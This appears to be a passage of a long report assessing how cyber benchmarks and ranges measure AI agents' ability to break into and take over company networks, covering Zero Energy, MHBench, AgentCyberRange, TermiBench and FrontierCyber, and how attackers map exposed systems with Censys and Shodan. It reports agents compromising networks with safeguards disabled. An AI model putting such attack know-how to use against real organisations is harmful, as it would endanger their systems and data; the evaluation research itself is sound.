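Zero Energy's endpoint protection worked automatically, and no security staff or defending AI responded to what it found. The water utility in CISA's exercise disconnected compromised machines within 20 minutes, while the fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. An agent facing staff like the utility's might move faster or more quietly, or it might repeatedly lose its foothold. The range can't show which of these would happen.

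Some protections were missing for practical reasons. AISI switched off several Windows security features that did not work well on the range's virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, makes credentials harder to steal, and the agents started without any. The software patches dated from before September 2026, and the network had no cloud login service, although AISI notes that most organisations now rely on one. On the other hand, Zero Energy had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that make many companies easier to attack. The agents had no internet access during the runs, and AISI thinks better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could have improved their results.

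AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. This caveat may matter less once open-weight models have comparable cyber abilities, which Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects during 2027. Developers cannot withdraw such models or monitor how people use them.

Haigh wrote that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. Zero Energy is evidence only for the takeover rate behind that judgement. The rest of his case relies on the NCSC's knowledge of the security practices it commonly sees, and Infosecurity Magazine reports his view that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one. That is a reasonable basis for advising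 companies to prepare, but it is an expert's judgement about network perimeters, not a measurement of whether the agents can breach them.

### Starts that supply more than a connection

Other tests start the attacker further inside the network. Mohammad Mamun of Canada's National Research Council and his colleagues built a small Windows network to study lateral movement. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) describes the start as a foothold with few rights on a workstation that belongs to the domain (position 6), but its two scenarios give the attacker more access than that. In one, an administrator is logged in to the machine the attacker controls. In the other, the attacker already has administrative rights on a jump server, a machine from which staff reach the rest of the network.

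They also varied how much guidance the agent received while keeping its starting position the same. GPT-5.1 completed all nine tasks in an expert's plan for the simpler scenario, but only 2 of 10 when it had to write its own plan. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 9 of 9 with the expert's plan and 5 of 20 with its own. The completion rates are not strictly comparable, because the agents chose their own tasks when they wrote the plan, and each figure is the best of several runs with models from 2025. But the differences are large enough to show that the starting position is only part of the help an agent gets in a test. Zero Energy started its agents further from the goal than this network did and also gave them no plan.

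A range can contain help that the instructions don't mention. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses two networks in which an earlier intruder has left malware and ways back in. The design follows military exercises, which often assume that a breach has already happened. With no defender, an attacking agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took over both networks. An agent in such a network might benefit from the earlier intruder's work, so its success could reflect more than its own ability to find weaknesses.

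### MHBench and Incalmo

MHBench tests movement between machines but does not start the agent inside the network. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic present the benchmark in *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025). It consists of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. The researchers designed ten of the layouts by hand, partly from reports of real attacks, and generated the other thirty by algorithm. In ten networks the agent must steal data, and in thirty it must gain full control of certain machines. None of the networks has defenders.

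One of the hand-made networks follows the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, in which the attackers entered through web servers with a publicly known flaw. The agent receives its goal and a range of external addresses. In the run that Singer and colleagues describe, it scanned those addresses, found vulnerable web servers and took control of one, but got no further from there. It then took control of another, found a stored login on it and used that login to reach the company's databases. The agent therefore started from position 2 and gained its own foothold.

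The distinction matters when people sort such tests by whether they begin before or after a breach. Mamun and colleagues call AutoAttacker, an earlier attack system, "strictly limited to post-breach phases". That description would be wrong for MHBench, at least for its Equifax network.

The first stage in MHBench is still much simpler than at a real company. The agent does not have to work out which addresses belong to the target. All the flaws are already public, and Incalmo, the attack system that Singer and colleagues built, has a library of tested exploits for them. In another of the networks, one model took control of all 15 external web servers, so it did not have to choose between useful machines and decoy hosts, which offer no route to the goal. The dead end in the Equifax network tests some of the same judgement, though the agent discovers that it is a dead end only after breaking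 in.

In Incalmo, a language model chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry them out. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo obtained at least one valuable machine or set of data in 37 of the 40 networks, given five attempts at each. The best of the earlier systems, in which the same model wrote its own commands, did so in 3. Incalmo succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks and obtained everything of value in 9.

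The earlier systems' low scores are weak evidence of what they could have done from inside the network. Singer and colleagues examined ten of the networks in detail and found that two of these systems could locate external web servers but struggled to find the flaws in them. In one run, a system tried three unrelated exploits and gave up. An agent that fails at the web server never gets to look for the login behind it, so a test that starts outside and reports only the final result cannot distinguish an agent that is bad at getting in from one that is bad at every stage of the attack.

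The three networks Incalmo never solved required scans from both outside and inside. The model seemed not to understand that the same network looks different from different places. A test that starts the agent inside and keeps it there might never expose this weakness, because the agent sees the network from only one place.

Mamun and colleagues object that the conventional programs hide the errors agents make when they write commands themselves. This is a fair criticism of Incalmo but not of MHBench, where a model can also work unaided. When Singer and colleagues replaced all the programs with agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed in all three networks they tried. That was a limit of models from 2024 and 2025. The Astra models built and repaired their own tools on Zero Energy, so newer agents may no longer need such programs.

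### Reading a score from a long chain

A range with dozens of steps tests whether an agent can carry out a plan over several hours, which short challenges do not. It also turns small differences in per-step reliability into large differences in the final score. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones has the same chance of success, s, and one failure ends the run. The agent then completes the range with probability s^32. Kimi K3's 10% completion rate requires s to be 93%, while the later Mythos Preview's 60% requires a little over 98%.

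This steepness may partly explain the jump from no solutions to a perfect record on Zero Energy. Irregular found that average success on CyScenarioBench, its own suite of multi-stage attack scenarios, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. That gain is large, but it suggests steady improvement past the level needed to solve Zero Energy rather than a leap from no ability to complete mastery.

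If every step were equally hard, Kimi K3 would be expected to complete about 12 steps on average and the first version of Mythos Preview about 18, but they reached 17 and 22. This suggests that the early steps are easier than the later ones. In a real attack on a well-guarded company, the hardest step could instead come first.

That possibility also gives testers a reason to start the agent inside, where every run provides information about the later stages. At the 3% success rate of the earlier example, ten whole runs would produce no successes about three times in four, and the tester would learn almost nothing about the agent's work after entry. One run on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so running hundreds of attempts to observe a few complete ones would be possible but expensive.

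AISI points out that when an agent stalls on a range, the progress curve cannot show whether it lacked the technical skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also treats comparisons between models on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its larger set of short tasks, because it has so few ranges. Building more takes a lot of work, as *Zero Energy*'s five months suggest. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes the cost of building and maintaining networks with many machines as relatively high.

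Repeated runs on one network measure how reliably an agent succeeds there, while tests across many networks show how much its success depends on the network. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra twelve times on Zero Energy, a single strong design. MHBench has 40 networks, and the same version of Incalmo succeeded every time in most of them and never in three others, which repeated runs on a single network could not have shown. But MHBench's networks are undefended, and Singer and colleagues acknowledge that companies publish little about what their real networks look like.

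## Benchmarks that make the AI agent break in from outside

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests six AI systems on a benchmark from Fudan University in Shanghai. Like MHBench, the benchmark makes agents break in, but it gives them less to work with. It has one track for attacks on websites and another for attacks that spread through a company network, and it varies how much help the agent gets in each.

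### Two tracks and three hint levels

The web track has 15 real web applications, including WordPress and the forum software phpBB, with 110 listed flaws. Of these, 56 are one-day vulnerabilities, which are already public but which many users have not yet patched. Another 18 are zero-days, which the researchers had reported to the developers. The researchers added the remaining 36 themselves and placed them behind ordinary functions, so an agent has to use the application for a while before it can find them. The agent sees only what an outside visitor sees. To get credit for a flaw, it must produce a real effect, such as reading a hidden value from the database, at the address the benchmark lists for that flaw.

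The internal track has 8 simulated company networks with 156 machines, of which 43 lie on an intended attack path and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services. Some networks run antivirus software, some occasionally restart machines to test whether the agent can keep its access, and some have a simulated defender that reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins.

The agent starts outside the network in this track, although Liu and colleagues call it the post-exploitation track. It gets the addresses of one or more entry points and has to break into an entry machine before it can reach anything else. Neither track covers phishing, Windows domains or cloud accounts, so the agents can get in only through software flaws, weak passwords and similar mistakes.

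The table shows how success varied with the hint level. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and had the highest success rate on both tracks. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Track and hint level | What the agent is told | GPT-5.5 | Average of the six systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, level 0 | The application's address | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| Web, level 1 | Also which pages are vulnerable | 32.1% | 19.3% |
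| Web, level 2 | Also the type of each flaw | 33.0% | 20.4% |
| Internal, level 0 | The addresses of the entry points | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Internal, level 1 | Also the layout of the network | 32.5% | 13.9% |
| Internal, level 2 | Also the specific flaws and other clues | 46.3% | 23.0% |

Liu and colleagues describe the agent at Level 0 on the internal track as receiving only the entry point's address. But in their sample prompt they also tell it to examine the entry services and "identify the exploitable one", and warn it not to spend equal effort on hardened or decoy entries. These instructions reveal that at least one of a few addresses is exploitable, which makes Level 0 close to position 3 in the earlier table, where the agent starts outside with a host known to be vulnerable.

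The web track's prompt is closer to position 2, an address and no other information, because it includes a statement that the site may contain any number of flaws. But it also includes an instruction to keep looking until the agent's budget runs out, which implies that there is something to find.

### Why the two tracks' rates are not comparable

With the least help, GPT-5.5 scored about twice as high on the internal track as on the web track. The two rates measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that breaking in is twice as hard as what follows.

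The web track counts the flaws an agent finds, but an attacker doesn't need to find them all. GPT-5.5 found 16% of the flaws in an average run. Across its three runs, it found 31 of the 110 flaws (28%) at least once, and at least one flaw in 12 of the 15 applications (80%). The last figure is the most relevant to someone attacking Calder's dealer portal, but it is too high as an access rate because many of the flaws would not give an attacker a foothold. Fourteen of the 110 are cross-site scripting flaws, which work against a site's other visitors rather than its server, and 13 only let one user reach another user's data or functions.

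The internal track is scored by how many machines the agent takes. Its published percentages all fit a total of 41 machines, close to the 43 on the attack paths, so the decoys apparently take up the agent's time but don't count as failures. Because the machines depend on one another, an agent that can't get past the entry machine takes nothing in that network. On some of the eight networks, even good agents got no further than the entry point.

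The agent also has a limit of 150 steps on a web application and 500 on an internal network, with a two-hour time limit for either.

Multiplying the two rates also does not give a valid estimate of the success rate for a whole attack. The product, about 5%, would count the break-in twice, because the internal track already includes one. Measuring how much having to break in lowers the agent's success rate would require a version of the internal networks in which the agent starts with control of the entry machine, which AgentCyberRange does not have.

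### Where the agents failed

Liu and colleagues concluded that poor exploration was the main cause of failures on the web track. Agents tended to stay on the obvious pages. The researchers measured each flaw's depth as the number of interactions needed to reach it from the starting address. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws at depth 2 but only 11% at depth 6. On Calder's dealer portal, a flaw at depth 6 might be on a page that appears only after a dealer has logged in, opened an order, changed it and asked for a new quotation. Flaws at that depth may also be harder to exploit once found, so poor exploration may not explain the whole decline.

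The hints are a more direct test. When the researchers named the vulnerable pages, GPT-5.5's success rate doubled, and the average across the six systems nearly doubled. Liu and colleagues report a largest gain of 21.8 percentage points in their text, but the largest in their results tables is 19.1. Naming the type of flaw as well added little for most systems.

A doubling suggests that GPT-5.5, working alone, was finding about half of the flaws it could exploit. Search is therefore an important obstacle, but not the only large one, since GPT-5.5 still failed on 68% of the flaws when given the right page. Some of those failures may be due to the budget, since 150 steps have to cover an average of seven flaws per application. The rest must come from difficulty working out which input is vulnerable or making the attack take effect. An evaluation that gives the agent a vulnerable address therefore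 removes a large part of the task but leaves another hard part.

On the internal track, a map of the network did not help on average, but naming the specific flaws did, with GPT-5.5 rising from 32.5% to 46.3%. These results don't show that search matters only outside a network, because the level 1 hints on the two tracks differ. The web hint gives the locations of the flaws, while the internal hint gives only the connections between machines. A proper comparison would need a hint that identifies the vulnerable internal machines without naming their weaknesses, and no hint level does this.

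In the failures that Liu and colleagues examined on this track, agents spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. They often couldn't rank machines by what they exposed and where they might lead, as an experienced tester would. Liu and colleagues do not say what share of the effort was wasted. In one network, though, GPT-5.5 surveyed the entry services, dropped several that led nowhere, found the vulnerable one and took machines in two deeper segments before it got stuck. Agents also missed things on machines they had taken. After breaking into a company wiki, for example, they did not search it systematically for the passwords that would have opened the next system.

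The results varied widely from run to run. Of the 31 flaws GPT-5.5 found on the web track, 14 turned up in only one of the three runs. On the internal track, it attacked the same vulnerable messaging service in two runs. It failed in one using Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made exploits, and succeeded in the other with an exploit it wrote itself. This is a problem of exploit reliability, which a test that starts after the break-in cannot measure. Unreliable exploits may keep an attacker out entirely if there is only one chance to get in, but they matter little if the attacker can keep trying without being noticed.

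The scores leave out some of what the agents achieved. GPT-5.5 found an unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for AI image generation, that could let an attacker write files outside the intended folder and perhaps take control of the service. The agent got no credit because the flaw was not on the benchmark's list. Real attackers are not limited to a list, so the 16.1% probably understates how often the agent found something useful.

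These rates are also out of date. The study used a version of GPT-5.5 from April 2026, and later OpenAI models have solved Zero Energy, as Help Net Security reported. A newer model would probably score higher at every hint level. It might also depend less on the hints, because a model that explored every page unaided would gain nothing from being told which ones were vulnerable, but only a new run of the benchmark could show this.

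### Sound services around a weak one

*Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TermiBench, an earlier benchmark from Fudan with 510 test machines built from 30 published flaws in 25 programs. The agent receives only a range of network addresses and has to find the machine, work out what runs on it and obtain a shell. The vulnerable program runs alone on 30 of the machines. On the other 480, it runs beside one, three, five or seven programs without a known weakness, with 120 machines at each level.

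Any one service that the agent examines may therefore not be vulnerable, but at least one on the machine always is. An agent that checks every service patiently enough will reach it, whereas at Calder it might do the same and find nothing.

The choice of flaws also favours the attacker. Mai and colleagues kept only flaws that they could reproduce in free software and that let an attacker run code remotely. They drew the programs without flaws from the 14 most common in large internet scans, which is realistic. But they used no more than seven because few home computers run more, and a company's servers may be quite different.

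Even so, the agents that existed in 2025 hardly ever obtained a shell. Some lost track of what they had learned as the output piled up, and others failed because they had no ready exploit for the service. Mai and colleagues' system, TermiAgent, solved more than eight times as many of these tasks as the best earlier agents, but only about 1.7 times as many capture-the-flag challenges. The eightfold gain is large partly because the earlier agents solved so few tasks. Still, the difference between the two gains suggests that capture-the-flag scores are a poor guide to which agent is better at breaking in.

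TermiAgent's advantage also comes partly from its large library of exploits, which its developers prepared for automatic use. The library covers 1.8 times as many flaws of the relevant kind as Metasploit does. As with Incalmo, the result depends on both the model and its tools.

### What the agent knows about the flaw

CVE-Bench uses 40 critical published flaws to test attacks on web applications, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. The difference between its one-day and zero-day settings matters a lot for unaided access, because a one-day attacker already knows what to look for and only has to exploit it, while a zero-day attacker has to discover the weakness.

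The newsletter lists GPT-5.5 at 93.1% on CVE-Bench for a single attempt. CVE-Bench has two settings and the newsletter gives only one figure, so it's unclear how much the agent knew about the flaws. On its first run through AgentCyberRange's web track, the same model found only 19% of the flaws. The scoring rules probably explain much of that gap. Liu and colleagues point out that CVE-Bench checks whether the agent has achieved one of a fixed set of severe effects, through any part of the application, while AgentCyberRange gives credit for each listed flaw separately. An agent that breaks an application in one way and misses six others would do well under the first rule and badly under the second. The CVE-Bench rule is better suited to measuring whether an agent can gain a foothold, provided the agent had no description of the flaw.

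A vendor's test from November 2026 gave the models even more information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of its practice applications and had every model investigate the same 100 leads. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, found 93% of the flaws in every run. The larger DeepSeek V4 Pro had found 8% on AgentCyberRange's web track, where it was given only an address. The two tests used different applications, model versions and supporting software, so the difference can't be attributed to the leads alone. But a list of leads replaces much of the search with checking. A Security's figure of $0.81 per confirmed flaw leaves out the cost of discovery, so it doesn't measure the cost of finding a way into a company.

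### Starting from a company's public website

Two other tests from 2026 combine the break-in with the takeover of a whole network. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, built two simulated environments. Mediafax, a Romanian news outlet that summarised a WIRED article on the test, says that in one of them the models had to enter a corporate network through a public website. In the other, which was harder, they had to compromise one company to reach the network of another. This is also a form of initial access to the second company's network, since the attacker comes from outside and enters through the first company.

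OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use, met 27 of the 31 objectives in the harder scenario, and DeepSeek's open-weight model met 21. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* gives their averages over both scenarios as 81% and 73%. If these are simple averages, the OpenAI model met about 75% of the objectives in the scenario that began at a website and DeepSeek's met about 78%, so the open model did at least as well as the restricted one there.

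These are shares of objectives met, so they don't show how often a model completed the whole attack. Most of the objectives were presumably behind the website, in which case both models must have got past it. How hard that was depends on what Vals told them. The Geek says the models carried out multi-step instructions. If those instructions laid out the route, the hint level was high.

An attacker with many possible victims can tolerate a low access rate if each attempt costs little. Mediafax reports that one attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. At DeepSeek's price, attacking all 100 companies in the earlier example would cost $200 to $300, not counting the work of finding them.

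The consultancy Booz Allen gave AI models no credentials in the harder version of its test. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Anthropic's Mythos broke in from outside and took over the domain in that version, while every other model failed. Three of the models that failed had managed a full takeover in the easier version.

However, a model's ranking could change with the software it used. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models, but it rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen connected it to software that runs hacking tools and keeps the model on task. Some of the models that failed to break in from outside may therefore have lacked suitable tools more than the underlying ability.

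### Real systems without a planted flaw

In all the tests so far, the designers know of at least one way in. In FrontierCyber, a suite built by the evaluation company Irregular, they don't necessarily know of one. The model attacks current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route, and has to reach a goal that the testers can verify. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model "is not told where to look or how to attack". Depending on the challenge, it may have to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

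GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%. Irregular sorts the challenges by how difficult it predicts they will be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty predictions were not very accurate below the top grade. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Testers apparently struggle to predict what an AI agent will find difficult in real systems, as does an attacker choosing among Calder's exposed systems.

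The successes are strong evidence of an ability to find flaws, because nobody had made sure the challenges could be solved, but they are weaker evidence about initial access, because some of the challenges concern a different part of an attack. Irregular describes three of Astra's discoveries. One was a flaw in a widely used database system that would let anyone who could reach the server over the network run commands on it. This could be a way in if a company exposed the server to the internet. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. The third let a phone app change text messages it was only supposed to read, which helps only an attacker whose app is already on the phone.

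Failures on FrontierCyber are harder to interpret than failures on the other benchmarks. When an agent misses a listed flaw in AgentCyberRange, the flaw is known to exist, but an unsolved FrontierCyber challenge may have been beyond the model or may have had no practical solution. This makes FrontierCyber less useful for diagnosing an agent's weaknesses but closer to what an attacker faces, since an attacker who fails at Calder's gateway also can't tell which explanation is right.

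### What the tests still supply

All of these agents are given a target. AgentCyberRange gives them web addresses, TermiBench gives them a range of network addresses, and FrontierCyber gives them a particular product and goal. None of the agents starts from position 1, with only a company's name. An agent that does well on AgentCyberRange's web track might still not look for the test server that Calder's engineer forgot.

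AgentCyberRange's prompts also state that the agent has authorisation for everything in the environment, and the web prompt includes the instruction to "act decisively". The benchmark does not penalise the agent for attacking a server that belongs to somebody else. Even with this authorisation, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 trials on the internal track. Liu and colleagues excluded those trials from its success rate, but such refusals would matter to a criminal who had only the public version of a model.

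Except in FrontierCyber, the target is also known to be breakable, which changes what a sensible agent should do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 20% chance per hour of getting into any target it is able to break. After ten failed hours on a benchmark machine, the agent can still be sure that a way in exists, and the next hour again offers a 20% chance. Now suppose it is attacking real companies and could break into only one in ten. After ten failed hours at one company, the chance that it can break into that company has fallen to about 1%, so another hour there has roughly a 0.2% chance of success. An hour on a new company would have a 2% chance.

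The persistence that earns a high score on a benchmark would therefore waste most of a real attacker's time. AgentCyberRange's decoys and TermiBench's services without vulnerabilities partly test an agent's judgement about when to give up, because an agent that leaves a dead end early has more steps left for the rest of the network. But an agent gains nothing in any of these tests by correctly deciding that a whole target is not worth attacking.

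## What attackers meet at a real perimeter

None of the tests described so far makes an agent find its own targets on the open internet. A real attacker can start that search from maps of the internet that commercial companies keep. These maps contain many errors, some of which researchers have measured. A faithful test of the first stage would have to include those errors along with the exposed systems.

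### How Shodan and Censys work

Shodan and Censys are search engines for devices and services rather than web pages. Shodan started in 2009, and Censys began in 2015 as a University of Michigan project and later became a company. A customer can search for every server in a country that runs a particular mail program, or for the systems registered to a particular firm. An attacker interested in Calder Pumps could therefore learn a lot about its perimeter without sending it any traffic.

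Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, describe how their company builds its map:

1. The scanner sends connection requests to internet addresses. Each address has about 65,000 numbered ports, and a program may be listening on any of them. Censys tries about 200 ports on every address each day but needs nine months to get through them all, so it also uses statistical models to guess where other services are.
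2. When a port answers, the scanner works out what kind of service it has reached and completes the opening exchange, as an ordinary user's software would. The reply often includes a banner, a piece of text that names the program and its version.
3. Censys compares the reply with about 10,000 known patterns to infer the product, the version and any published flaws in that version. It adds the registered owner of the address and its approximate location.
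4. The scanner returns at least once a day, and Censys deletes a service that has not answered for 72 hours.

Censys never tries to exploit a flaw or get past a login. It infers from a server's replies whether the server is vulnerable.

Scanning IP addresses one by one misses most websites. A hosting company can put hundreds of sites at one address, and the server shows each site only to visitors who request it by name. Censys gets the names from public logs of website security certificates, among other records. If Calder's dealer portal is on shared hosting, the attacker needs to know its name, because the address is registered to the hosting company.

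Shodan publishes less about its methods. Bennett, Abdou and van Oorschot (2021), in *Empirical Scanning Analysis of Censys and Shodan*, put five servers online and recorded every visit from the two engines for 47 days. Shodan appeared to divide the internet's addresses among its scanners, while most of Censys's scanners contacted all five servers. When Durumeric and colleagues put 100 decoy servers online in September 2024, Censys found them in an average of 12 hours and Shodan in 77. If somebody at Calder switched on a test server for a weekend, it would probably appear in Censys but might never appear in Shodan.

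### Exposed and unpatched systems

Censys listed 794 million services in 2024, and some parts of that total change quickly. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Censys found AI software exposed at 267,915 addresses in July 2026, up from 164,088 nine months earlier. The most common product was n8n, which people use to connect AI agents to other services. Of the n8n servers that reported a version, 76.1% ran one with at least one critical flaw, and these servers store the credentials for every service they connect to. The AI agent OpenClaw was first released with a control panel in January 2026. Six days later, two of its panels were exposed, and by 7 April the number was 85,478. AISI took longer than that to build Zero Energy, so a range that copies a typical perimeter may be out of date by the time it opens.

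Other parts of the perimeter hardly change. Censys followed four business products from January 2024 to May 2026, and the share of servers running the oldest versions moved by about one percentage point or less. These are probably abandoned machines that nobody will upgrade. Owners of one product, the file-transfer program Cleo MFT, upgraded at a median of 1.9% a month until criminals began exploiting two critical flaws in it. By January 2025, 63% of the Cleo servers still online had moved to a newer version.

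The largest recent case concerns PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Five days later, about 32.4 million services still reported a vulnerable version and 9.9 million had switched to a fixed one, according to Censys figures in IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026). About 24 million services ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which the developers published no finished update.

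How quickly a site received the fix depended mostly on who maintained its server. For IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026), the company followed 87,865 websites that did not show a fixed version on 22 October:

| Who updates PHP | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The owner of a rented cloud server | 12.5% | 22.7% |

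Two websites that look the same to a visitor can have very different chances of being vulnerable. A realistic test perimeter would have some systems patched within days, some patched late and a few that everyone has forgotten. Zero Energy, for example, had no forgotten machines.

### Errors in the map

Many services run on ports that a scanner wouldn't try first. By convention, web servers use ports 80 and 443. Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric (2023), in *LZR*, scanned samples of the internet and found only 3% of unencrypted web services on port 80. A scanner would have to try 25,000 ports to find 90% of them. Services on unexpected ports were also less secure. Only 11% of remote-login services on those ports required a cryptographic key, compared with 26% on the standard port. Many of these systems were home routers and cameras, so a company's perimeter is probably more orderly. But an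 agent that checks only the usual ports could easily miss the server that Calder's engineer forgot. Censys estimates that it finds 98% of services on the ten busiest ports and 62% across all ports.

The opposite error occurs when a port answers but has no usable service behind it. Firewalls often reply on behalf of the machines they protect. Izhikevich and colleagues found that 16% of apparent services on popular ports, and 40% on less popular ones, never accepted data. A few hosts seem to offer a service on nearly every port. They made up about 2% of the addresses that accepted data, but produced three quarters of the unidentifiable services on less popular ports. Five Canadian government networks contained 77% of these hosts, and the researchers traced the behaviour to one brand of firewall. In Censys's more recent sample, 0.2% of hosts behaved similarly, but they produced more apparent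 services than all the genuine hosts combined.

Some systems are honeypots, decoys that defenders put online to attract and record attacks. In its PHP2Shell count, Censys discarded about 850,000 services that reported version numbers PHP had never released, roughly one for every fifty that reported a real version. This probably undercounts honeypots, since a more careful decoy would report a real version. Attackers do fall for honeypots. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon's honeypots recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the flaws became public.

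Records also go out of date. Durumeric and colleagues looked up 10,000 random addresses in five search engines and then checked whether the listed services still existed:

| Engine | Services it claimed to list | Estimated share of records that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 92% |
| Shodan | 810 million | 68% |
| Netlas | 877 million | 49% |
| Fofa | 3.1 billion | 20% |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% |

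Censys ran this comparison of itself with its competitors, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The large differences are plausible, though, because some of ZoomEye's records were more than three years old. In their independent test in 2020, Bennett and colleagues changed a page on each of their servers every day. Censys recorded 25 of the 235 changes and Shodan recorded 19, but Censys had not yet begun the daily visits it now describes.

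An engine can also mislabel what it finds. Shodan reported 216,000 systems running CODESYS, a program that controls industrial machinery, but Durumeric and colleagues could confirm only about 2,600 in the Shodan records they checked. Shodan had been searching one port for replies that contained the words "operating" and "system", which many ordinary web servers send. Censys (2026) also reduced its count of exposed industrial control systems from 138,000, the total reported by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), to 134,000 after deciding that some of the hosts were probably not control systems.

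Attackers often struggle to tell who owns a system. About 70% of the exposed control systems are on consumer and mobile networks, according to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), and the registration records there name the telephone company instead of the water utility or factory that runs the equipment. This hinders an attacker who wants one particular utility, but not an extortionist who will attack anybody. Owners of rented cloud addresses are also hard to identify, because an address can pass from one customer to another within hours. An agent that relied on last week's record of Calder's addresses might attack an unrelated company.

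### Misleading version numbers

Scanners usually assess whether a server is vulnerable by checking its software version. *Expanding Access, Exposing Risk* (2026), a study of devices connected through the Starlink satellite network, matched the software descriptions in Censys records against the US government's database of flaws. *CRITICAL* (2021), Shadowserver's regularly updated description of its reports on vulnerable Microsoft Exchange mail servers, states that "most vulnerability assessments are made on the version observed".

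This method produces errors in both directions, so the figure of 32.4 million is neither an upper nor a lower limit. Linux distributors often backport a fix, adding it to an old version of a program without changing the version number, and a scanner then lists the repaired server as vulnerable. But 57% of the PHP services in the Censys count, or 58.4 million, did not reveal a version. If they were as poorly patched as the others, about 44 million more would be vulnerable, though administrators who hide the version may also be quicker to install fixes.

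In most benchmarks, the version a server reports reliably shows whether it is vulnerable. A more realistic test would include servers that report an old version but have the fix, and servers that report no version. The agent would then have to look for other evidence or accept the uncertainty.

### A system missing from its owner's list

An organisation may know less about its own perimeter than an attacker does. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear energy research, learned this after intruders compromised its internet-facing applications. FedTech's *How Idaho National Laboratory Turned a Cyberattack Into a Zero-Trust Roadmap* (2026) recounts the case as told by Robert Roser, the laboratory's head of cybersecurity. Investigators eventually attributed the attack to APT41, a group linked to China.

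The laboratory had no inventory of the applications in that part of its network. One developer had put online an application that still accepted its default credentials and used a software library with a known flaw. "They just walked right in," Roser said. The laboratory's security tools detected a problem but were not allowed to react, because users had complained that the tools slowed their work. Staff noticed the intruders within 24 hours and took all the internet-facing applications offline after about 36 hours.

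The break-in needed little skill once the attackers had found the application. A test built from the laboratory's records would have left the application out, so an agent could have failed the test even if it was able to carry out the real attack.

Idaho's problem is common. Durumeric and colleagues say that some of Censys's customers have hundreds of thousands of exposed systems across dozens of cloud providers, and struggle to notice when a new one appears. CISA warned in July 2026 that mobile modems at industrial sites may be missing from the operators' documents and routine scans. Attackers had been reaching control equipment at water systems over the internet and locking the operators out.

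### Exploits that work on one server and fail on the next

Even if the attacker finds a server at Calder that actually has the PHP2Shell flaws, an exploit that worked elsewhere will probably fail there. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) explains that the attack depends on how the program's memory is arranged, which varies with how PHP was built, the extensions it has loaded and the application running on it. An attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target and cannot see the result directly.

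How PHP connects to the web server also matters. PHP's developers demonstrated a complete attack on one common arrangement, used with Apache. They said another, common with nginx, was also susceptible, but nobody had shown a complete attack on it when IPinfo reported on the flaws. The PHP version in a banner is therefore not enough to determine whether the published attack would apply.

Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell were widespread in the two weeks after the fix, but confirmed break-ins were much rarer. The security company Wiz had seen no complete success in its own data. Dream Research, another security firm, found a campaign that took full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run on PHP. Firewalls from one manufacturer probably resemble each other more than web servers do, so one adapted exploit may have worked on many of them.

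These reports don't show how often attacks succeed. Honeypots and network sensors count attempts, many against systems that never had the flaw, and victims may not notice a break-in or may keep it secret. Even when investigators know about a break-in, they can be wrong about the method. Palo Alto's research team first reported that attackers had used PHP2Shell to enter a European government's network, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how they got in.

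Metasploit, the public collection of exploits mentioned earlier, gives each exploit a reliability rank. The ranks come from the people who write and review the exploits, and there are seven:

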